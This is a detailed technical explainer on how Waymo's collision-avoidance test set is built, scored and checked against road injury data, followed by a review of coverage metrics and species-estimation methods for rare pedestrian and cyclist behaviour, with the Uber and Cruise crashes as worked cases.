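Waymo builds the test set roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list possible conflicts in a scenario language, which combines types of road user, where each one starts and ends, their manoeuvres, the road layout and the traffic signals. They drop combinations that lie outside the ODD or can't end in a collision, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They also add factors that make a conflict harder, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or a low sun.
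2. They compare the list with the US crash databases FARS, CRSS and CISS to check that it includes every known type of crash.
3. They take realistic speeds and accelerations from SHRP 2, dashcam footage and the traffic that Waymo's own cars have recorded.
4. They compare the list with conflicts from Waymo's road testing and add what is missing.
5. They group the finished tests by type of conflict and road user, and compare the ADS with the NIEON driver model in each group.

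Starting with the language instead of crash records allows the list to include conflicts that have not yet led to a crash. But the list can contain only what the language can express. A child who hesitates halfway across the road has the same start, end and manoeuvre as one who doesn't, so the language gives both the same description.

Most of the tests began on a closed track, where a Waymo car recorded staff acting out an encounter at a safe distance. Dummies replaced people when even a staged version was too dangerous. Engineers then changed the positions or speeds of the other road users in the recording to create a near collision. Recorded sensor data preserves much of the noise present in real detection, but engineers had to simulate the data entirely for things a track lacks, such as light rail.

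The San Francisco and Phoenix set contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 "safety groups", and 48% of them, or about 6,200, involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

Waymo also checks that each group contains tests of useful difficulty. It runs NIEON with several response times and looks at whether the failure rate changes. Suppose NIEON fails 20 of 200 pedestrian tests, and a version that responds 0.2 seconds later fails 34. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so Waymo can use the group to distinguish a good driver from a slower one. If the slower version fails only 22, most of the tests are probably too easy or impossible, and Waymo adds more tests.

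This is a sensible way to compare an ADS with a human but, like relying on crash records, it makes testing less likely to find failures that only a machine would make. Kusano and colleagues argue that adding easy tests would not affect the result because the ADS and NIEON would both pass them. To find machine-specific faults, they rely on Waymo's other methods, including replays of much more recorded driving.

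### New tests for denser streets

Waymo already had a test set for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and used it as the starting point. Real conflicts were too rare in its recordings to show what else the denser streets required, so it measured how often the ingredients of a conflict occurred:

| What Waymo's cars encountered | Compared with Chandler | Tests that Waymo added |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 pedestrians within 10 seconds | 50 times as likely (San Francisco) | A person or group breaks away from a crowd into the car's path |
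| Scooter or skateboard riders passing within 3 m at over 5 m/s | 17 times as often | A rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or travels the wrong way along the road |
| Street parking | 34% more | A person emerges from behind a double-parked vehicle or jumps from the back of a box truck |

In one scooter test, a pickup truck parked near the corner also hid the rider from the car.

The counts are good evidence that these settings deserved more tests, but weaker evidence that the simulated behaviour is realistic, because counting people in a crowd doesn't measure how often or how fast they run into the road.

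Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The box truck test counts as much as a far more common scenario, so nobody can convert the results into collisions per mile. Kusano and colleagues say the programme isn't meant to estimate a crash rate.

### What counts as a pass

The ADS has to do at least as well as NIEON in every safety group, across all vehicle tests, and across all pedestrian and cyclist tests. Grouping prevents a good result against turning cars from hiding a bad one against running children. In each group, Waymo compares the numbers of collisions and "serious injury events".

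A serious injury event is a collision in which the estimated chance of an injury of at least grade 3 on a standard six-grade scale, where 3 means "serious", reaches a threshold:

| Who the ADS collides with | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Child pedestrian | 1.5% |
| Other pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 10% |
| Another vehicle | 5% |

The threshold for children is lower because Waymo's formula for pedestrian injuries ignores age, and the lower part of a car's front is more likely to strike a child. The lower threshold is a rough correction, but in the right direction.

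Counting only collisions above a risk threshold discards information about those below it. If an ADS hit 100 adults in simulation, each with a 9% risk of serious injury, about nine would be seriously injured, but the count of serious injury events would be zero. The collision count would still include all 100.

Waymo also makes NIEON respond faster in pedestrian and cyclist tests than in vehicle tests, by lowering the fixed part of its response time. The standard is therefore stricter where a collision is likely to do more harm. NIEON's result is also the best of braking, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a real driver has to choose one. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the response times, so outsiders can't tell how much stricter the pedestrian standard is.

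The ADS met the criteria for both collisions and serious injury events. The paper doesn't give collision counts for the ADS or the model, or the margin in any group, so readers can't tell whether the ADS avoided nearly every pedestrian or only just matched the model.

A lower collision count does not always mean safer driving. In one scenario group with pedestrians crossing, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it because the group still met the criteria. That decision may well have been right, but it relied on human judgement to override a worse score.

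### Seventy scenarios on the track

Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. The automated driving system stays in control even if it is about to hit something, so Waymo can run these tests only with soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies. The track evidence is therefore stronger for vulnerable road users than for other cars.

Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most of the tests, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A simulated car that is ahead has usually braked later, so the simulation is harsher than the real test.

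A simulator can meet both conditions and still be wrong in individual tests. If the real car hit the dummy in three tests and the simulated car hit it in three different ones, the totals would match although the simulator was wrong six times. "Most of the tests" also allows the simulated car to brake too well in almost half of them. And a car that is further ahead can sometimes clear a pedestrian's path before the pedestrian arrives, in which case the simulation would understate the risk of a collision. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator overstated collisions as intended, but give no results for individual tests.

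When Waymo ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the group's size. In an average group of about 370 scenarios, that is five or six collisions. This variation matters little if the ADS beats NIEON easily, but it could decide the result if the two are close.

### The 106 events that were missing

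The most revealing check compares the test set with what happened on the road. Waymo's test drivers sometimes took over from the ADS, and engineers then simulated what it would have done if left alone. Waymo reviewed 419 of these simulations in which the ADS was the responder and a collision followed. The test set did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

25.3% ± 1.96 × √(0.253 × 0.747 ÷ 419) = 25.3% ± 4.2%

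or 21% to 29%. The calculation treats the events as independent. If several came from the same awkward driveway or the same software fault, the true interval is wider.

The share of all road conflicts that were missing could be well below a quarter, because the sample includes only events that the ADS would have failed, and engineers had already been improving the ADS on the conflicts in the set. If 5% of conflicts were missing and the ADS failed in those about six times as often as in the rest, the missing ones would make up about a quarter of its failures. Some of the simulated collisions may also be false alarms, because the other road users in the simulation may not have reacted as real people would.

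The figure also provides little information about pedestrians. Vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways accounted for 46 of the missing events, and Kusano and colleagues don't say who was involved in the other 60. The result also depends on how similar two events must be for one to "cover" the other. A reviewer who counts any child emerging from behind any vehicle as covered will find far fewer gaps than one who also requires the events to match on whether the child stopped.

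Even so, the check is strong evidence that expert lists and crash databases were not enough. Waymo had been developing its ADS for over a decade, and road testing still turned up 106 failures that were not on the list. Waymo added scenarios for all of them. A single check can't show that the set is converging on a representative sample, which is how Kusano and colleagues describe it. To show that, Waymo would have to repeat the review with new events and publish a falling share of failures missing from the list, say 25%, then 15%, then 8%.

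### Why the test set stays fixed

Waymo tests each release on a finite set of scenarios, which it adds to over time, instead of using an adaptive search to look for new weaknesses in each release. Kusano and colleagues explain that two releases are hard to compare if they are tested on different scenarios. They also want an answer within weeks, and trying every combination of speed, clothing and vehicle shape could make the set hundreds or thousands of times larger. Waymo uses other simulations to look for unknown failures, and adds what it finds to the set.

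Overfitting could improve a system's performance on the tests without improving it on the road. Riedmaier and colleagues warned of this for tests that are few, fixed and public. Waymo's tests are numerous and private, which stops rivals from tuning to them, but Waymo's own engineers still can because they may run the tests on individual software changes during development.

Suppose the ADS fails 100 of 1,000 tests, and engineers try 20 changes that make no real difference. If each result varied independently by chance, the best of the 20 versions would fail about 82 tests. That version would appear to cut failures by 18%, but it would be no safer on the road. In practice, the apparent improvement should be smaller because similar versions mostly fail the same tests, though it grows with the number of changes engineers try.

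The usual remedy is to hide some tests from engineers until the final check. Kusano and colleagues don't mention doing this. The review of road-testing events partly serves the same purpose, because engineers can't tune software to an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Pedestrian and cyclist injuries on the road

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist, whoever was at fault. It estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 65 that injured a cyclist, which makes Waymo's counts 93% and 86% lower.

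Waymo doesn't publish confidence intervals for these two results, but they can be calculated from the counts. A count of 7 crashes is compatible with a true average of about 3 to 14, and a count of 9 with about 4 to 17. The human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty. Waymo raises police figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

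*Rise of the machines* offers a very different benchmark. In this preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used police-reported crashes across whole urban areas, with no allowance for unreported ones. The table applies three benchmarks to Waymo's 7 and 9 crashes:

| Human benchmark | Pedestrian crashes expected | Reduction (95% interval) | Cyclist crashes expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
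|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 93 | 93% (84% to 97%) | 65 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| Waymo's, without unreported crashes | 63 | 89% (77% to 96%) | 44 | 80% (61% to 91%) |
| IIHS, whole urban areas | 23 | 69% (37% to 88%) | 14 | 34% (from 25% more crashes to 70% fewer) |

The last row is too harsh on Waymo, because Waymo's counts include injuries that nobody reported to the police, and its cars spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more often. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing the dense city with a much wider urban area. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do is strong, since the reduction holds even against the harshest benchmark.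 For cyclists, the evidence depends on Waymo's adjustments being at least roughly right.

Teoh and colleagues also made their own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the report of every incident and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but the results for vulnerable road users were inconclusive:

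| | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The cyclist result rests on so few crashes that Waymo could be either much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. It doesn't contradict Waymo's later figures, which cover five times the distance. However, the 68% is a result about cars, not about pedestrians or cyclists.

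Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco (35%) might reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report. It also called the average human driver far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a system safe. According to Quartz (2026), analysts cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

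None of this establishes whether Waymo's vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about 0.6 pedestrians in 271 million miles, so even zero pedestrian deaths over that distance would be very weak evidence. For the same reason, Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths.

### Do the road results confirm the tests?

Waymo deployed a release that had passed its tests, and the release injured fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. This result is consistent with the tests predicting road safety, but it is weak evidence that they do. Waymo doesn't deploy releases that fail, so nobody knows whether those would have injured more people. The cars are also never drunk and keep to speed limits, which would reduce injuries even if the collision tests were worthless.

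Comparing one release with the next would be more informative, but pedestrian injuries are now too rare for that. At Waymo's current rate, a release that drives 50 million miles can be expected to have about 1.3 crashes that injure a pedestrian. A bad update that doubled the rate would raise the expected number to 2.6. A rule that flagged any release with three or more such crashes would miss the bad update more than half the time, and would also flag one in seven normal releases.

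A better check would use the 35 safety groups. If the simulations are informative, the ADS should have more conflicts and contacts on the road in the groups where it only narrowly outperformed NIEON than in those where it did so by a wide margin. Minor contacts and hard braking are common enough to count. Waymo presumably has the data for this comparison, but outsiders would need the group scores, which Kusano and colleagues don't give.

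Some serious crashes have causes that the tests don't cover. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from several months of 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

### The school buses

Waymo's failures around school buses fall outside the tests for a different reason. US drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to Claims Journal, the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

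In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles after sending them a software update, which it said had reached every affected car by mid-November. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the violations that followed it.

Collision Avoidance Testing could hardly have caught this fault, because here the ADS is the initiator. If no child is in the way, there is no collision, so the violation affects neither the test score nor Waymo's injury record. A fleet could therefore have excellent figures on both while repeatedly taking a risk that leads to a collision only once in thousands of times.

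A simulated test for this fault would have to check whether the car stays stopped, and run long enough to catch it driving on. A ten-second scenario that ended with the car stationary behind the bus would record a pass even if the car was about to move. The Claims Journal report does not describe how Waymo tested the update before releasing it.

### What other operators publish

Waymo is hard to compare with its rivals because they publish much less data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025) that only Waymo had released enough data for a rigorous analysis of its safety. They all work for Waymo, but Teoh and colleagues also found too little data on the other operators. US rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and the others publish few mileage figures or none.

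Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes that people might have reported to the police involving driverless cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Two of these crashes involved pedestrians and one involved a cyclist. Waymo had 64 such crashes, one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts can't show which company's cars were more dangerous to pedestrians. Nuro's *Fractional Collisions* explains a scoring method in useful detail, but scoring is only one part of a release test.

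In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Waymo's published scoring would not capture injuries from dragging, because it estimates a pedestrian's injuries from the impact speed and ignores what the car does next.

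## How is coverage of rare pedestrian behaviour judged?

Coverage is hard to measure because testers can count the behaviours they have tested, but nobody knows how many things a pedestrian might do. Zhang and colleagues call the number of possible driving scenarios "virtually infinite". Waymo learned that its test set missed 106 of 419 simulated collisions only because road testing had supplied events that were not in the set.

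*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two conditions for a useful coverage measure: it must give a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Miles driven and failures found don't qualify, because neither has a known maximum. A qualifying measure has to represent the range of human behaviour as a countable set, such as a list of categories or a grid of values, so the result depends heavily on who defined the set and what they left out.

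### Checking tests against a list

The simplest measure is category coverage:

category coverage = categories with at least one test ÷ categories on the list

Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Triangulating the future*, drew up such a list for encounters between cyclists and automated vehicles. The team, mostly from Delft University of Technology, worked as follows:

1. They reviewed 16 publications and coded the scenarios in them by road layout, direction of movement, weather and other variables.
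2. They interviewed eight safety researchers, four in the Netherlands and four in Norway, and extracted 14 situations from the transcripts.
3. They combined the results into 20 scenarios and asked the same eight researchers to rate how likely each was to end in an accident, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Group | Scenarios | Highest-rated scenario | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 6 | A vehicle turns right across a cyclist going straight | 4.38 |
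| Passing | 4 | A vehicle comes out of a driveway | 3.25 |
| Overtaking | 6 | Someone opens a car door in the cyclist's path | 3.75 |
| Merging | 4 | A tram or car closes in on a cyclist riding between tram tracks | 3.00 |

Experts can add events that are still rare in crash records. The eight researchers expected most of the scenarios to become rarer with automation, but "phantom braking", when an automated vehicle stops hard for no visible reason, to become more common. A cyclist riding close behind could easily hit the vehicle. Some road evidence also supports their top rating. Berge and colleagues cite video observations of automated shuttle buses in which the shuttles failed to yield to cyclists going straight in 38% of right-turn encounters, though the fault may be specific to that manufacturer.

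The ratings are much weaker evidence than the list. The lowest, 1.88, went to a vehicle approaching the cyclist at right angles. Yet such approaches account for 38% of cyclist deaths in Europe, according to crash data cited in the article. The raters explained that the drawing showed too little about priority, speed and visibility. Because the same eight people supplied many of the scenarios and then rated them, the questionnaire could not reveal a danger they had all overlooked.

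A developer who ran one test in each of the 20 categories would reach 100% coverage, even if every simulated cyclist rode steadily in dry daylight. None of the 16 publications specified night, rain or snow, although the interviewed researchers recommended studying rain and darkness. The list has no scenario set in a shared space, where people walk and cycle among cars. Losing balance appears only as a possible complication in three scenarios. Berge and colleagues meant the list for research, so these gaps are not really faults in their study, but a developer who used it as a release checklist would have the same gaps in their testing.

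*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) starts with 21 driving behaviours of the vehicle and combines them with road and weather conditions to produce families of scenarios. A developer could label fleet recordings with these behaviours to see which ones the fleet had performed, but the paper leaves that check to future work.

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* says that whoever lists the behaviours to test must either offer an arguably complete classification or justify what they exclude. A category called "any other behaviour" would make the list nominally complete, but no single test could represent that category.

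### Testing pairs and triples

Many rare situations combine ordinary factors, and a list of categories usually leaves most combinations untested. Combinatorial coverage counts them:

coverage of pairs = pairs of factor values that occur together in at least one test ÷ all possible pairs

Take eight factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Person | Adult, small child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle |
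| Movement | Walks steadily, runs, stops halfway, turns back |
| Place | Crosswalk, junction without a crosswalk, mid-block, bus stop |
| View | Clear, parked car, van, queue of traffic |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit street at night, unlit street at night |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, low sun |
| Car's speed | 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h |
| Other traffic | None, oncoming, close behind, stopped ahead |

Testing every combination takes 4⁸ = 65,536 tests. Testing every pair takes far fewer. The eight factors form 28 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 pairs in all. A single test contains 28 of them, so the minimum is 448 ÷ 28 = 16 tests. The pairs don't fit together perfectly, so the real number is somewhat higher, but 28 tests are enough. (The tester also has to remove impossible pairs, such as low sun on an unlit street at night.)

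This is very good value if two factors are enough to cause a failure. If the failure needs more, the same 28 tests will often miss it:

| Values that must coincide | Possible combinations | Contained in one test | Most that 28 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 448 | 28 | 100% |
| Three | 3,584 | 56 | 44% |
| Four | 17,920 | 70 | 11% |

Suppose the ADS fails only when a small child turns back behind a van on an unlit street. This failure depends on four values occurring together, so a test set that covers every pair of values will probably not include it. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests and every group of four at least 256, but a simulator can run thousands, so developers have little reason to stop at pairs.

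Testing all 65,536 combinations would still not include a child who falls over, because the table has no value for falling. A combination also counts as covered after one run with one timing, even if the child appeared so far away that any car would have stopped.

### Filling the ranges

Parameter coverage deals with timing, speed and distance by asking how densely the tests fill each range. The tester usually cuts each range into bins:

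parameter coverage = bins with at least one test ÷ all bins

In the example of the child and the van, the child comes into view 5–30 m ahead of the car. Suppose the developer divides that range into ten bins of 2.5 m and runs one test in each. In the bin from 7.5 to 10 m, a test at 9.5 m ends with the car stopped 0.25 m short of the child's path, so the bin counts as covered and passed. But the car needs 9.25 m to stop, so it would hit the child if the child came into view anywhere from 7.5 to 9.25 m ahead, which is 70% of the bin.

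Narrower bins reduce the problem but greatly increase the number of cells to test. Four parameters with ten bins each make 10,000 cells, and doubling the bins per parameter makes 160,000. Most of the new cells lie far from the boundary between stopping in time and colliding, where an extra test adds almost no information. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated that matching the mileage needed for a statistical proof of safety would take about ten times as many scenarios as a developer could feasibly simulate.

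*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of bins for measuring coverage as arbitrary and points out that a tester who covers 100% of them still doesn't know the remaining risk. Counting bins gives a situation that occurs daily the same weight as one that occurs once a century.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp look one step earlier, at the database from which developers take their scenarios and ranges. None of their four measures counts how densely the parameter values fill a range. They check instead whether the database contains the right kinds of scenario and whether those scenarios account for what is in the recordings:

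| Measure | What counts as 100% | What a perfect score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | Every scenario category contains enough examples with every tag, such as "truck" | Categories and tags that nobody listed |
| Time | Every moment of the recordings belongs to a scenario | Moments that fit only a very vague category |
| Actors | Every road user who comes near the car is in some scenario | Someone who is in a scenario only while far away |
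| Actors over time | Every road user is in a scenario for the whole time they are near the car | People the sensors never detected |

For tags, the formula is

coverage = Σ min(n, N) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N is the number of examples of one category with one tag, and n is the number wanted. Suppose a database should hold ten examples of each kind, for pedestrians crossing from the left and from the right, with the tags "child" and "after dark". If the four counts are 40, 3, 25 and 0, coverage is (10 + 3 + 10 + 0) ÷ 40 = 57.5%. The 30 surplus examples in the first group can't make up for the missing ones in the last.

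De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on more than 200,000 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. With ten scenario categories, 18 tags and n = 10, tag coverage was 100%. Time coverage was only about 75%, because in the remaining moments no other vehicle was doing anything that fitted a category. Adding a category for an empty road ahead would have raised it to 100%, but De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would have the same effect. All the road users were cars and trucks, so a database can reach full tag coverage without containing any pedestrians.

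### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a way to estimate how common the types missing from a dataset are. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

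Suppose a fleet records 2,000 encounters with pedestrians, sorts them by type of behaviour, and finds 60 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a type not in the recordings is 60 ÷ 2,000 = 3%, or about one in 33.

If we set aside one of the 2,000 encounters at random, there is a 3% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 1,999, because 60 of the encounters are each the only one of their type. The next encounter on the street has almost the same chance of being a new type, provided that the street and the people on it stay the same.

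A related formula gives a minimum for the number of undiscovered types. *STADS* (2018) uses it in software testing, where the "species" are kinds of program behaviour:

undiscovered types ≥ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

If 25 types occurred twice, at least about 60² ÷ 50 = 72 types have not yet been observed. Together they make up 3% of encounters, so the average unobserved type occurs no more than once in 2,400 encounters. Observing most of them would take many times more data than the fleet has collected.

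Both estimates are unreliable in small samples. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example with 15 observations, three of which were of types seen only once. The estimate was 20%, close to the example's true value of 21%. It would have been 13% with two such observations and 27% with four. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) points out that a small sample may by chance contain no types seen only once, which falsely indicates complete coverage.

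Even an accurate estimate does not measure danger. The 3% might consist of people carrying ladders, or it might include children who run out and turn back. A low figure is not very reassuring either. Suppose a car meets one pedestrian per mile and 0.1% of encounters are of a new type. It then meets a new type about every 1,000 miles. US drivers kill one pedestrian per 465 million miles, so if one in 465,000 of the new encounters were fatal, they alone would match the national pedestrian death rate.

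### When has a fleet seen enough types?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a rule for when to stop collecting scenarios. They treat scenario types as coupons that a collector draws at random until the set is complete. Since the number of types is unknown, they add a hypothetical unseen type with a chosen probability p, then calculate how many scenarios it would take to see every type at least once. If the fleet has recorded more scenarios than that and the hypothetical type hasn't appeared, they conclude that no type with probability p or higher is missing.

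When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known ones, it determines the answer almost alone, and the rule of three gives about 3/p scenarios for 95% certainty. With several rare types there is no simple formula, so Hauer and colleagues simulated the draws:

| Known types | Scenarios needed at p = 1 in 1,000 | Scenarios needed at p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 |
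| City, 6 types | 3,063 | 29,988 |
| City, 30 types, half of them very rare | 46,007 | 47,876 |

These figures are for 95% certainty. They illustrate the method but are not evidence about real streets, because Hauer and colleagues invented three of the four distributions they tested. The fourth, the city with six types, came from US driving data that other researchers had sorted into predefined categories, so no new type could have appeared.

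The rule also limits only the frequency of each missing type, not the combined frequency of all missing types. Suppose 1,000 unusual pedestrian behaviours each occur in one encounter in 100,000. A fleet with 30,000 encounters would satisfy the rule for p = 1 in 10,000, but about 740 of the behaviours would still be missing from its data, and one encounter in 135 would involve one of them. The Good-Turing estimate would show this, because about 222 of the behaviours would have occurred exactly once, so a developer should calculate it as well as applying the rule.

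*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a long tail, finding enough of the unknown ones before deployment might cost too much, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

### Where one type ends and another begins

Both the Good-Turing estimate and the stopping rule assume that someone has already decided what counts as a type. If an engineer merged similar behaviours in the example with 2,000 encounters until only 10 types had a single sighting, the estimate would fall from 3% to 0.5% with no new encounters. A fleet may cover "child comes out from behind a vehicle" within a week if that is one type, but the same recordings have gaps once the engineer counts children who stop, turn back or fall as separate types.

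Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured this effect on highD. They trained a neural network to sort three-second motorway scenes into categories, repeated this with different numbers of categories, and applied the coupon-collector rule with p = 1 in 1,000:

| Categories | Scenarios needed for 95% certainty |
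|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The training set held 9,841 scenes, which was more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of the number needed for 128. Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of types made little difference, but their invented motorway types were all fairly common. Sorting scenes more finely creates rare categories, which take the longest to fill.

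The numbers are rough because Roßberg and colleagues ran far fewer simulations than the method required. They also balanced the data so that lane changes were as common as staying in lane, so the category frequencies don't match real traffic. They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. For pedestrians, a sensible test of whether two encounters belong in different categories is whether the car should respond to them differently. A child who stops halfway across the road clearly requires a different response from one who keeps running, whereas coat colour matters only if it affects detection.

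The estimates also apply only to the places where the fleet collected its data. Hauer and colleagues observe that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains. Even a complete collection from suburban Chandler would have contained little evidence of how crowds behave in San Francisco. The estimates also require encounters to be independent. If 2,000 encounters come from one school crossing over a month, the same children will appear repeatedly, and their habits will be mistaken for the whole range of human behaviour.

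### Would these measures have exposed past failures?

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's investigation, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. But it kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier movement. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

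Category coverage could have exposed this gap, since people cross away from crosswalks every day and any list of categories based on US crash records would include them. But *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* notes that experts sometimes derive scenarios from traffic law or the system's specification. A list derived from a specification that assumes all pedestrians use crosswalks would have left out people crossing elsewhere, just as the software did.

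Pair coverage would have done more, because it would have forced a test of someone pushing a bicycle mid-block, provided that the table included both "pushing a bicycle" and "mid-block". A finer grid of speeds and distances at crosswalks would not have helped. The design had left out people crossing mid-block, although this behaviour was well known and surely common in Uber's recordings, so the Good-Turing estimate would probably have been falsely reassuring.

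In October 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Few lists of pedestrian conflicts would include someone thrown by another vehicle, but the more serious gap was in what happened next. A standard scenario ends at contact, so a developer could have tested this very collision and still missed the dragging. What was needed was a list of things the car does after a crash, combined with where the person might be:

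| | Person clear of the car | Person beside the car | Person under the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays stopped | Test | Test | Test |
| Car pulls over | Test | Test | Test |

Full pair coverage of this small table would have required a test of the apparently fatal combination in the bottom-right cell. But somebody would first have had to think of including the person's position after impact, and identifying that factor takes a hazard analysis rather than a coverage formula.

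Waiting for driving data to include a pedestrian trapped under a car would not have worked. At the national injury rate, a fleet would need to drive about 138 million miles for a 95% chance of recording even one injured pedestrian, and far more for this rarer case. The measure of actors over time flags anyone near the car who is not part of a scenario, but it relies on the list of objects that the sensors have detected, and a person under the car easily disappears from that list.

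### People who are rare in the data

Some groups of people are missing from tests because they rarely appear in recordings, or because data collectors didn't count them separately. For example, US federal counts of pedestrian crashes leave out people in wheelchairs. If a developer allocated pedestrian tests in proportion to US pedestrian deaths in 2024, 2.4% of the tests would involve children aged 14 or under.

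Seeing a type once isn't enough to show that the ADS handles it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to types that a machine-learning system has met fewer than a minimum number of times. The general Good-Turing formula, which Vipulanandan and colleagues also give, shows roughly how this works:

share of encounters with types seen k times so far ≈ (k + 1) × (types seen k + 1 times) ÷ number of observations

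In the example with 2,000 encounters, 60 types occurred once and 25 occurred twice. Suppose another 15 occurred three times. Types seen fewer than three times then account for

3% + (2 × 25 ÷ 2,000) + (3 × 15 ÷ 2,000) = 7.75%

of future encounters, compared with 3% for types never seen at all.

Measuring how well the ADS detects a rare group takes far more data. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, the 2,000 encounters include about four wheelchair users. Even if the ADS detects all four, its true failure rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 53%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successful detections, which would require about 150,000 ordinary encounters. Meanwhile, the overall average would not reveal a problem. If the ADS missed 1% of other pedestrians and 10% of wheelchair users, it would miss 1.02% of pedestrians overall.

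People who fall are also physically hard to detect. A lidar with pulses 0.7 degrees apart vertically leaves gaps of about 37 cm at 30 m. A standing adult spans four or five rows of pulses, but someone lying on the road, perhaps 25 cm high, would be hit by one row at most. Falls also break the assumption that a person's next movement will resemble the last. Berge and colleagues note that cyclists may swerve or lose balance at low speed, particularly when they and a driver are working out how to pass each other on a narrow road. A suitable test would have the cyclist slow down to let the car through, then fall towards it.

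Instead of waiting for such encounters, developers can stage them with volunteers or dummies, or add the behaviour to a simulation, and set a minimum number of tests for each group, as the n in the tag formula does. But they should keep the staged encounters out of the Good-Turing calculation, which assumes a random sample. If a developer adds 100 staged encounters with wheelchair users to the 2,000 random ones, types that had occurred once will occur several times, and the estimate of what is missing will fall even though behaviour on the street hasn't changed.

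## What evidence do regulators and safety raters accept?

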